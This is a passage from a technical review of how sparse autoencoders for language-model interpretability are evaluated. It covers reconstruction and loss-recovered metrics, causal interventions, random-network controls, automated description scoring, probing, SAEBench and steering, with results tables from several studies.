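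Ayonrinde's comparison of equal and power-law quotas varies dispersal most directly, and greater evenness made the model's predictions worse. Researchers could use the same method to test how evenness affects interpretability and usefulness. They could train SAEs from scratch at several values of α between 0 (an equal quota for every latent) and 1 (roughly the measured power law), keep L0 and the training data fixed, and score the latents on both.

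## Testing whether a sparse dictionary is faithful to the model

Researchers test faithfulness by replacing a model's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, changing individual latents, repeating the analysis on an untrained network, or comparing dictionaries from separate training runs. Replacing activation vectors is the weakest test, because very different dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction.

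### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

In a substitution test, researchers replace x with x̂ and measure the rise in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. They often report the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − loss with x)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation vector. The score is 100% if the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss and 0% if it increases the loss as much as zeros do.

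Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the original activations, 12.50 with zeros and 3.75 with the reconstructions. The loss recovered is 8.75/9.50, or 92.1%. But the 0.75 rise in loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen to 47% of its original value. The score is high because replacing the activations with zeros damages the model badly. If the baseline were instead the average activation vector, with a loss of 6.00, the same reconstructions would score only 75%.

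The 92.1% matches a real result from Yin and colleagues, who report that score and a loss increase of 0.750 for a ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B, in their group of SAEs with an L0 near 40. The next table gives their results for TopK SAEs of the same size on the same layer.

| L0 | Squared reconstruction error | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.76 | 0.547 | 94.2% |
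| 40 | 2.41 | 0.328 | 96.5% |
| 80 | 2.07 | 0.219 | 97.7% |
| 160 | 1.71 | 0.125 | 98.7% |
| 320 | 1.30 | 0.062 | 99.3% |
| 640 | 0.79 | 0.031 | 99.7% |

The rise in loss is more informative than the score. It is about 18 times as large at an L0 of 20 as at an L0 of 640, while the scores differ by only 5.5 percentage points.

The same problem affects comparisons between methods at equal L0. The following figures are for Yin and colleagues' ReLU SAEs before and after they made the activation function learnable.

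| L0 | Rise in loss, ReLU with L1 | Rise in loss, learned activation | Loss recovered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.469 | 0.234 | 95.1% → 97.5% |
| 293 | 0.203 | 0.078 | 97.9% → 99.2% |
| 702 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 99.0% → 99.7% |

The new SAEs did at most half as much damage at every L0, yet the gain in the last row is under one percentage point. Small differences should also be interpreted cautiously because the evaluation rounded the Gemma losses to multiples of 1/64, or about 0.016. The losses for a TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 84 differ by two of these steps.

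#### What substitution cannot show about sparsity

The model receives only the reconstruction x̂, so the test doesn't evaluate the code that produced it. A higher L0 usually improves the score, even if the additional latents are meaningless. When L0 is too low, mixing several features in one latent can reduce the error.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that how well an SAE reconstructs activations can be a poor guide to whether its latents are correct. He trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. Each feature was present on 5% of inputs, and the network learned to represent the 22 most important ones. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activation vectors. He counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and the nearest latent's was at least 0.90.

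| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK | 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK | 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK | 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

The TopK SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. Its 11% recovery rate is what we would expect from chance, because a set of 128 random directions in eight dimensions has about an 11% probability of including one that matches a given feature this closely. An average input contains only 1.1 of the 22 represented features, so every L0 in the table is above the true one, and recovery worsens as L0 increases.

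### A certificate for the substituted model

A substitution test measures the loss on a sample of text. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* examines whether such measurements can support a guarantee about new text. Its framework uses the SAE's reconstructions to compute an upper limit on the original model's loss. If the reconstructions lose too much information, the limit is too high to be useful.

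The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the SAE on a calibration text and list every latent that is among the k largest on at least one token. This list is the pool.
2. On separate text, replace the activation vectors with reconstructions that use only latents in the pool, and measure the average loss R.
3. Measure the average absolute difference g between the original model's loss and its loss with unrestricted SAE reconstructions.
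4. Measure the share η of inputs that need a latent from outside the pool.
5. Add R + g + Δη, where Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, and then add a margin for sampling error.

The margin shrinks as the number of test sequences, N, grows. For a guarantee with 95% confidence, it is

2Δ√(ln 60 / 2N) + Δ√(ln 120 / 2N)

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with losses in bits, R is 6.21, g is 0.92, Δ is 16.97 and η is 0.29%. The first three terms of the bound add up to 7.17, and the margin for 10,000 sequences is 0.75. The original model's loss on new text is therefore at most 7.92 bits per token. Measuring the original model directly gives a tighter limit of about 5.5 bits, but gives no information about the SAE.

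The guarantee requires the test sequences, each 32 tokens long, to be independent random samples from the text it covers. The model and SAE must already be fixed, and the pool must come from separate text. The loss must also be bounded, so the framework mixes the model's predictions equally with a uniform distribution over all tokens, and the guarantee applies to this smoothed loss.

#### How demanding the certificate is

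Under the framework, a certificate is informative if its limit is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all had informative certificates at the layers chosen for the main comparison. In Llama, layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 passed this test, while layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would fail even with unlimited test data. Reconstructions at the early layers were less accurate, and the layers after them also amplified the errors. Layers differed much less in GPT-2 Small.

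Because the certificate is easy to pass, failing it is strong evidence against a reconstruction, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour. Llama's own smoothed loss is 5.29 bits, and the bound counts the damage from the SAE about twice, once in R and once in g. With a complete pool and enough data, an SAE could therefore raise the loss by up to about 5.8 bits per token and still pass. At layer 20, the SAE raised it by 3.4 bits, and the altered model chose the same most likely token as the original only 36% of the time. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 63% to 44%.

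The amount of data a certificate needs depends on the number of active latents. The next table shows roughly how many sequences were needed before a stricter version of the certificate, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, became informative.

| Latents kept per token | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 774,000 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 61,000 |
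| 64 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 128 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The experiment used existing SAEs and discarded all but the largest activations, so it does not show that SAEs trained to be sparser are less faithful. The Llama SAEs came from a collection trained with 192 active latents, so keeping only 64 may also have contributed to the failures in early layers.

Another experiment tested whether sparsity alone can explain the reconstruction. It randomly reassigned the activations to different latents, using the same reassignment for every input. L0 and the activation strengths did not change, but the gap g increased substantially in all three models, so the learned directions matter. This does not show that they are the model's own features, because a dictionary of meaningless directions could also be fitted to reconstruct well and would fail after the same reassignment.

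### Changing individual latents

Researchers can test the code itself with an intervention, in which they remove a latent or change its activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the latent's supposed meaning. The main difficulty is deciding what a good result would look like, since nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

#### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

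*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) constructs a standard for one task. GPT-2 Small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that find the repeated name, exclude it and copy the other one. The paper describes each prompt by the recipient's name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first.

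They then built a dictionary from these labels. For example, the direction for "the recipient is John" is the average activation vector over all prompts with John as recipient, minus the average over all prompts. They reconstructed each activation vector by adding the directions for the prompt's three properties to the overall average. This gives a sparse code with exactly three active entries, each with a known meaning.

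With this dictionary, we can change the recipient from John to Mary simply by subtracting the direction for John and adding the one for Mary. Makelov and colleagues counted an edit as accurate if the model's next token matched the one it produced when they instead inserted the activation vector from a real prompt about Mary. For SAEs, they allowed two changes, such as removing one latent and adding another.

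They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Otherwise, a very sparse dictionary could pass without separating the properties. Suppose it had a latent for every combination of recipient, repeated name and order, about 100,000 in all. One active latent could then represent any prompt, giving the lowest possible L0, and swapping that latent for another would produce a perfect edit. But the swap would overwrite all three properties even when the edit was meant to change only one.

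SAEs with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, while gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. An SAE whose directions stayed at their random starting values did significantly worse, so learning the directions helped.

The gated and TopK SAEs did best when Makelov and colleagues could choose whichever latents brought the activation vector closest to the target. They did less well when the researchers had to choose latents by how closely each one's activity matched the property. A group of latents can therefore help control a property even when their apparent meanings are a poor guide to which ones to change.

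Makelov and colleagues got their favourable results from gated and TopK SAEs trained only on prompts for this task, with k set to 3, the number of properties they had identified. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse than those trained on the task. The experiment therefore shows that a sparse dictionary can separate known properties when its training data and L0 suit them, but the SAEs researchers usually study have neither advantage.

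Makelov and colleagues also ran the substitution test in reverse, replacing each activation with the average activation plus the reconstruction error, x − x̂. If the SAE has captured everything the task needs, the model should do no better with this replacement than with the average alone. L1 SAEs trained on the task did well on both tests, but those trained on web text did not. The task-trained SAEs were still poor for editing the task, so good reconstruction did not guarantee separate, controllable latents.

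#### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Bal intervened on his small artificial network, where the true features are known. He presented each feature alone and checked whether its nearest latent fired. He then removed that latent and measured how much the network's output for the feature fell compared with its other outputs. He also forced the latent on when the feature was absent. He called a latent causally inert if it never fired when its feature was present.

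In a poor SAE with 13 active latents, the nearest latent was inert for 17 of the 22 represented features. Bal reports this in the abstract as up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 similarity bar, but the 22 are all the represented features, whether or not they passed, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed. This SAE had recovered about as many features as random directions would, so it is unsurprising that most of the nearest latents did nothing.

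A second run with stricter control over randomness gave more useful figures. Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. He lowered the threshold to 0.5 because he had to estimate each concept's direction from a few prompts.

| SAE | Passed the similarity bar | Of those, never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial network, 4 active latents | 22 of 22 features | 2 |
| Artificial network, 13 active latents | 18 of 22 features | 3 |
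| GPT-2 Small | 7 of 83 concepts | 1 |

One in seven is too few to estimate a rate for GPT-2, as the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 58%.

The five failures in the artificial network come from pairs of features that the network had stored in opposite directions along the same line. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. The SAE learned one latent for their line, pointing towards feature 1. Since activations cannot be negative, the latent fires on feature 1 but not on feature 8, even though the absolute value of its cosine similarity to feature 8 is 0.9997.

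Keeping the sign when scoring the matches would have revealed all five cases without an intervention, so the problem lies partly in the scoring. The cases are still a useful warning that even an extremely close match does not prove anything about when a latent fires. Feature absorption can produce the same symptom without opposite directions.

Removing one of these latents had no effect on the feature it had missed, because the latent was already inactive. But when Bal set the latent for features 1 and 8 to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other features' outputs. A latent's direction can therefore control a feature that its activation doesn't detect. Researchers need to test the encoder if they want to monitor a feature, and the direction if they want to change it.

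### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If a latent fires on one kind of text and has an accurate label, the pattern could come from something the model learned or could already have been present in the text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by training SAEs on networks with random weights.

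They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model
- the model with its original random weights from before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
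- the trained model with new random noise in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurred

Most of the SAEs were TopK with 32 active latents and 64 latents per dimension. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents. It then received texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the latent fired. Heap and colleagues scored its answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

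In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers. The noise version scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the trained and random networks. The result held in tests on a 160-million-parameter model with different dictionary sizes and with 16 active latents instead of 32. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

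Substituting x̂ for x would not have helped here. A random network predicts text very badly with either one, so its loss recovered has no useful meaning.

#### Whether sparsity reveals structure or creates it

The noise version counts against reading this result as evidence that SAEs produce interpretable latents from any data. Its latents did not get good labels, because descriptions of the text could not predict their activity when the same token had a different vector each time. However, this control shows only that a good label needs some consistent link to the text. An SAE might still impose a sparse code on data without sparse structure, and low label scores would not rule that out.

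A better explanation is that the interpretable structure was already in the text. A word such as "serendipitous" occurs rarely, and even a random network gives it a consistent vector. If later layers preserve some of the differences between words, an SAE can find a latent for that word even if the network has learned nothing about it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve sparse structure in their input or strengthen or even create it, but leave open which.

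The trained and random networks differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, measured as entropy. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. The random networks' latents mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe, while the trained models also had latents for more general patterns.

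Heap and colleagues object to using a high average label score as evidence that an SAE has found learned features. They accept that some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and that an SAE trained on a random network may faithfully describe that network's simple computation. They also note that language may be a special case, because rare words are often meaningful units. In an earlier study of chess, where a useful concept need not be rare, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

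A sparse, well-labelled code can describe either the input or the model's computation. To show that it describes the computation, a researcher could compare how feature activations spread over tokens in a trained network and a random one, or use an intervention. Makelov and colleagues used edits to distinguish learned directions from random ones, but their control randomized the dictionary, not the model.

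### Agreement between training runs

If sparsity picks out a single correct dictionary, SAEs that start from different random weights should all learn it. To check, researchers match each latent in one dictionary to the most similar latent in another and average the similarities, or count the matches above a threshold. SAEs often fail this test, as Barez and colleagues report.

The threshold has to allow for chance similarity, which depends on the number of dimensions. With 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.09. With 128 random directions in eight dimensions, as in Bal's network, it is about 0.83 if we ignore the sign. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore be strong evidence of agreement in a language model but no evidence in Bal's network.

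Bal's results suggest that consistency depends on L0. A TopK SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features in each of three runs, so the runs must have learned similar latents for every feature. With six active latents, it recovered 53% on average, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The L1 SAE closest to an L0 of 4 recovered 77%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. When runs recover only some of the features, they may recover different ones.

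In the second, more controlled run, the SAE with four active latents again recovered all 22 features and had two inert latents. With 13 active latents, the share of features recovered rose from about 11% to 82%, and the number of inert latents fell from 17 to 3. Bal explains that the new procedure led to different weights, but the change is far greater than the earlier variation between runs, so the figures for the SAE with 13 active latents are weak evidence. He concludes that researchers should repeat causal tests whenever they retrain an SAE.

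ConSDL, which has no encoder, was more consistent between runs than SAEs, so some disagreement between runs may come from the encoder rather than from ambiguity in the activation vectors. Runs can also differ in their individual latents but agree on the subspace those latents span, as would be the case for dense latents.

Getting similar scores across repeated runs is not evidence that the latents are stable. Yin and colleagues repeated each main experiment three times and found almost identical reconstruction errors, but every repetition started from the same trained SAE.

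Training runs can agree with one another even when their latents are wrong. In the earlier example with two features and one latent, every successful run would learn the same direction, tilted 32 degrees away from the true feature, with a similarity to it of only 0.85. Feature absorption can also recur in every run. Agreement may therefore only reflect an error that the training objective consistently produces, although disagreement does show that at least one dictionary is incomplete or wrong.

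## Testing whether sparser dictionaries are easier to interpret and more useful

Even if a dictionary is faithful, people may not understand its latents or have any use for them. Researchers usually measure interpretability by having a language model describe each latent. Sparser dictionaries tend to get better descriptions, but less sparse ones, with a higher L0, do better on other tests.

### Scoring a latent by its description

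Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, score latents with a language model that acts as a judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, applied this procedure to 90 SAEs. For each latent, it has four steps:

1. Run the SAE on ordinary text and cut out windows of 21 tokens. Twelve surround the latent's strongest activations, seven come from places where it fires less strongly, and ten are random.
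2. Show the judge ten of the strongest windows and five of the weaker ones, with the active tokens marked. The judge writes a short description of when the latent fires.
3. Show the judge the remaining two strong windows, two weaker ones and ten random ones, without marks. Using only its description, the judge lists the windows in which it expects the latent to fire.
4. Compute the share of these 14 windows that the judge classified correctly. A window counts as active if any activation in it exceeds 1% of the latent's highest.

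Suppose a latent fires only on the word "subpoena", and the judge describes it correctly. Of the 14 test windows, four contain the word and ten are random text from sources such as recipes and football reports. The judge picks out the four and scores 14 out of 14. A vague description such as "legal language" would score almost as well. If one random window came from a contract instead, the judge would wrongly include it but still score 13 out of 14, or 93%.

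Rare latents score well partly because random windows almost never activate them. The following table shows the effect of firing density, assuming a latent fires independently on each token and is active in all four non-random windows.

| Firing density | Active random windows, out of 10 | Score for always answering "none" | Score for always answering "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 71% | 29% |
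| 1% | 1.9 | 58% | 42% |
| 3% | 4.7 | 38% | 62% |
| 10% | 8.9 | 8% | 92% |

For the rarest latent, a judge that marks no windows as active is still right 71% of the time, and a useful description only has to pick out four windows. At a density of 3%, about half of the random windows are active, many of them perhaps weakly, and the description has to distinguish them from the inactive ones. At 10%, the judge can again score well without understanding the latent, by marking every window as active. Activations in real text tend to cluster, so fewer random windows would be active than in the table.

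Rare latents also did better on a harder test. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) counted a latent as interpretable only if the judge predicted its activity on unseen text with at least 50% accuracy. Only about a fifth of latents passed. A latent for the word "you" scored 100%, while one that fired on nouns following a modifier scored 10%.

They tested 1,000 latents from each of three SAEs with different encoders. In a standard encoder, longer activation vectors produce larger pre-activations. Naihin and Stambler's cosine encoder instead computes

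eᵇ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + c

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the activation vector x points in the direction of the latent's weights w. With a = 1, this works like a standard encoder. With a = 0, it ignores the vector's length. In one version all latents share a single learned value of a, which settled at about 0.26, and in the other each latent learns its own, with an average of 0.08.

| Encoder | Interpretable, low density | Interpretable, medium density | Interpretable, high density |
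|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.3% | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| Cosine, shared a | 24.3% | 21.4% | 18.0% |
| Cosine, separate a | 23.5% | 19.5% | 14.3% |

All three SAEs had the most interpretable latents at low density and the fewest at high density. This does not mean that low-density latents are more faithful, since Heap and colleagues found that even latents from random networks can get good descriptions.

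### Why descriptions and probes favour different L0 values

In sparse probing, researchers choose a concept in advance, find the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it, and train a simple classifier on only one or a few of those latents. They score the dictionary by the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

To test the effect of sparsity alone, Naihin and Stambler trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 50 million tokens for each and changing only k. They calculated description scores from 200 latents per SAE, and probing scores from classifiers that used a single latent, averaged over eight datasets with labels such as language, profession, news topic and sentiment. The cosine encoder here is the version with a separate a for each latent.

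| k | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable latents, standard | 53.0% | 39.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| Interpretable latents, cosine | 49.5% | 44.0% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 21.5% |
| Probing accuracy, standard | 65.3% | 69.5% | 67.8% | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Probing accuracy, cosine | 73.3% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 78.8% |

The share of interpretable latents fell by more than half as k rose from 10 to 160. With 200 latents, sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, so the fall is too large to be due to chance. Part of it may be due to mean firing density, which rose from 0.015% to 0.24%.

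Probing accuracy was lowest at k = 10 and highest at k = 80 with both encoders, but this evidence is weaker. Elsewhere in the paper, Naihin and Stambler report accuracies of 53.0% and 69.4% for standard SAEs that appear to have the same settings as the one that scored 73.1%. These three accuracies span a wider range than the accuracies across all values of k in the table. It is still plausible that very low L0 hurts probing, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found this, with performance peaking near an L0 of 200.

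We can see why the two tests disagree by imagining 100 French texts and 100 texts in other languages. A very sparse dictionary splits French across ten latents, such as one for French texts about cooking and one for French texts about sport. Each fires on ten French texts and nothing else. A less sparse dictionary has a single latent for French, which fires on 95 of the French texts and wrongly on ten of the others.

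A classifier using only one narrow latent identifies ten of the 100 French texts and correctly classifies all 100 of the others, so its accuracy is 55%. With five narrow latents, accuracy rises to 75%. The broad latent alone gives 92.5%. But the narrow latents would probably get better descriptions, because each has an exact meaning and never fires outside it.

Probing accuracy is highest at an intermediate L0, because feature absorption at low L0 makes latents miss cases they should fire on, while too high an L0 makes them fire on cases they shouldn't.

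The tests also examine different latents, since description scores average over a sample of the whole dictionary, whereas probing depends only on the best latents for a few concepts. Naihin and Stambler's main experiment shows that probing accuracy can change substantially while sparsity stays fixed and interpretability barely changes. With k = 80 and 500 million training tokens, replacing the standard encoder with a cosine encoder raised probing accuracy from 66.7% to 81.3%, averaged over three training runs. The share of interpretable latents was 20.1% with the standard encoder and 19.2% with the cosine encoder, and reconstruction was equally good with both.

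Naihin and Stambler trace the difference to long activation vectors, which can take up many of BatchTopK's active slots. Among the standard SAE's latents with no counterpart in the cosine SAE, 86% of activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. This length has little effect on the model, because the model rescales each vector before using it.

The new latents also allowed cleaner edits. When Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 latents that probing had selected for a concept, the intended effect was 21.8 times the side effects with the cosine encoder and 1.4 times with the standard one. However, the standard encoder was better at detecting sentiment, and the evidence for the cosine encoder was weaker in deep layers of models that use a different kind of rescaling.

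### The SAEBench tasks

Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction at a given L0 necessary but not sufficient, so SAEBench combines eight tests.

| Test | What a good dictionary allows |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replacing activation vectors with reconstructions without harming the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Predicting a latent's activity from its description |
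| Sparse probing | Detecting a concept from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Detecting a word's first letter without unexplained gaps |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language people speak there |
| Unlearning | Removing knowledge of biology while keeping other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing gender from a classifier meant to detect professions |
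| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing one concept without affecting classifiers for others |

They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came in seven designs, including L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka. Readers can therefore compare designs at similar sparsity, or compare sparsity levels for the same design and size.

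Many scores depended strongly on L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise testing new designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because an apparent improvement at a single value might only reflect a small difference in sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, especially at an L0 of 40 to 200, although they were slightly worse on the traditional measures of sparsity and reconstruction.

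Wang and colleagues ran six of the tests on SAEs with 16,384 latents and L0 values from about 50 to 820. They summarize the trends as follows:

- Description scores were best at low L0 and gradually declined.
- Loss recovered was high throughout and rose towards its maximum as L0 increased.
- RAVEL and spurious correlation removal mostly improved up to a moderate L0. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the results were less reliable at the highest values.
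- Sparse probing needed relatively few latents to capture much of the available information.

Wang and colleagues favour a compact code to limit absorption, which they say increases when more latents are active. Chanin and colleagues instead found more absorption at lower L0, and their explanation of how sparsity causes absorption supports this finding. Wang and colleagues may have misread the direction of the trend, because their graphs show the complement of the absorption rate, so higher values mean less absorption.

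No single L0 is best across these results. Someone who wants to read individual latents has reason to choose a lower L0 than someone who wants to edit the model's knowledge of a fact. An SAE that scores well against other SAEs may still not be worth using, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

### Detecting concepts with and without an SAE

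An alternative to sparse probing is a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activation vectors. It can use every dimension, so researchers expect it to do well on data like its training data. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped SAEs would do better on new kinds of data, because they thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training set.

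Smith and colleagues tested this on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test set included new jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful.

The linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Classifiers using a single SAE latent did worse, although the best came close in some cases. Classifiers using five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but still lost more accuracy than the linear probe on new ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

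Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, particularly at low L0, but did not close the gap. The reconstructions were missing some of the necessary information. On the new prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original vectors. After the extra SAE training, it scored 0.039 lower.

The experiment compares using an SAE with not using one, so it does not isolate the effect of sparsity. It also slightly favours the linear probe, which benefited from a data problem the team found by inspecting the SAE's latents. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless training data contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison.

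In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) got similar results when they tried probing on a broader range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE classifiers rarely performed best, and had an advantage only when many training labels were wrong or possibly when there was little training data. The classifiers did better on simple concepts that closely matched one latent.

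Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find problems in datasets. In one set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single latent was about as accurate as the supposedly correct labels. But they could find accidental patterns just as well by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

Some studies have reported better results for SAEs, at least partly because of the probes they used for comparison. SAE classifiers often combine activations from every token in a text, so they can beat a linear probe that uses only the last token, as in positive results on Gemma models that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. The apparent advantage of SAEs shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added linear probes that could also use every token. Researchers at Anthropic, who also combined activations across the prompt, found a slight advantage for SAEs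 in detecting biology-related misuse.

#### Whether probing is a fair test

After these results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of their reasoning. He argued that a classifier limited to a few SAE latents might not generalize better than a linear probe, even if the SAE separated the model's activations perfectly into meaningful latents. The experiment therefore tested an assumption about which classifiers generalize well, and a negative result is not evidence that the SAE failed to find the right latents.

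Marks would prefer to test uses that depend on people understanding the latents. For example, suppose a classifier is meant to predict professions from biographies, but gender and profession coincide in all its training data. A researcher could identify the latents for gender and remove them without data that separates the two. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully, but simply deleting gendered words from the text also turned out to work well, so he accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

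A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so failing at it counts against SAEs whatever the reason. The size of the gap also suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concept. They also said the team had changed its priorities because of several failed applications and problems such as absorption and missing features, not because of this experiment alone.

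Marks's objection is a good reason not to treat probing as a test of faithfulness. But for someone who only needs a detector and has labelled data, the linear probe is still the better choice, because it was more accurate and did not require training an SAE.

### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods can make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. With an SAE, steering means adding a latent's direction to the activation vectors or fixing its activation at a high value. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it includes the concept (C), whether it follows the user's instruction (I), and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

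3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any one rating makes the whole score 0, so a method cannot score well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the question.

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple methods steered better than SAEs. Asking the model to include the concept worked much better than SAE steering or LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights. They compared existing SAEs, which had fairly high L0 values, with other methods, so the results do not show whether a sparser SAE would have done better.

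#### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs to test whether an SAE's interpretability predicts how useful it is for steering. They used five designs (L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated) and six L0 values on each of three models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's description score and steering with AxBench's method, and averaged both over 100 latents per SAE.

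Kendall's τ measures how well the ranking of SAEs by interpretability agrees with their ranking by steering performance. It is 1 if the more interpretable SAE in every pair also steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relation. For all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs.

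The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs.

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each value comes from just 15 SAEs, so only the one for an L0 of 50 differs significantly from zero (p = 0.003). Each column holds sparsity fixed and varies the SAE design and the model, so the table shows how well interpretability predicts steering at a given L0, but not whether lowering L0 improves steering.

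Wang and colleagues also grouped the SAEs by design, and τ ranged from −0.20 for Gated to 0.42 for JumpReLU. Each group includes all six L0 values but mixes the three models. To isolate the effect of sparsity, we would have to compare the six SAEs that share both a design and a model.

#### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Many latents have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues tried choosing latents by their effect instead of their description. They gave the model the words "From my experience," and recorded the probability p of its most likely next token. They then amplified one latent and measured the change in −ln p. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, −ln p falls by 0.59. They selected the latents with the largest changes in either direction.

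The next table compares average steering scores, out of 2, with no selection of latents, with selection by the output score (an earlier measure of a latent's effect), and with selection by the new measure.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

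Selection at least doubled the score in every model, though the scores were still low. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply 41%, 37% and 13%. The gains are probably also somewhat overstated, because they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

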